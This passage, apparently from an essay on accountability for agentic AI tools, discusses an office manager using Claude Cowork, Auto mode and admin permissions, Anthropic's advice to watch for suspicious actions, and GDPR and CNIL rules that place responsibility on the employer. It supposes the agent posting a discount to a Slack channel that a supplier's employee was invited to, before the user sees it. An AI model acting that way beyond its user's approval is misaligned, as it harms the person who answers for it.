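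This rule gives people a good reason to grant less access, and it works best when the person who answers for the agent also chose its limits. In the office manager's case, several people make those choices. An owner decides whether Auto mode is available, the accounting connector's publisher labels its tools, and a colleague may have invited the supplier's employee to the Slack channel. The office manager wrote the request, but if Claude posts the discount in Auto mode, she may not see the message before it goes out.

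She can't easily check her employer's choices either. Anthropic shows her the same message whether the organisation's policy or her role blocks a tool in Claude. An administrator can view her effective role and see which role granted each permission.

Anthropic nevertheless tells users on its administrator page to watch for suspicious actions and to limit browsing to trusted sources. The office manager can limit browsing this way and keep sensitive files out of the attached folder. Watching for suspicious actions is much harder, and impossible while a scheduled task runs overnight. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for what she asked for and the messages she saw and approved, and her employer responsible for the tools and modes it left on.

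Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is answerable for that processing. This is normally the employer, not an employee who uses the company's tools to do her job. The definition of agentic AI in a paper by the French data protection authority, CNIL (2026), closely fits cowork-style agents. It covers systems based on generative models that make decisions autonomously, carry out complex actions and interact with outside services, "avec ou sans validation humaine" (with or without human approval). Requiring the office manager to click "Allow" before each message therefore doesn't take Cowork outside that definition.
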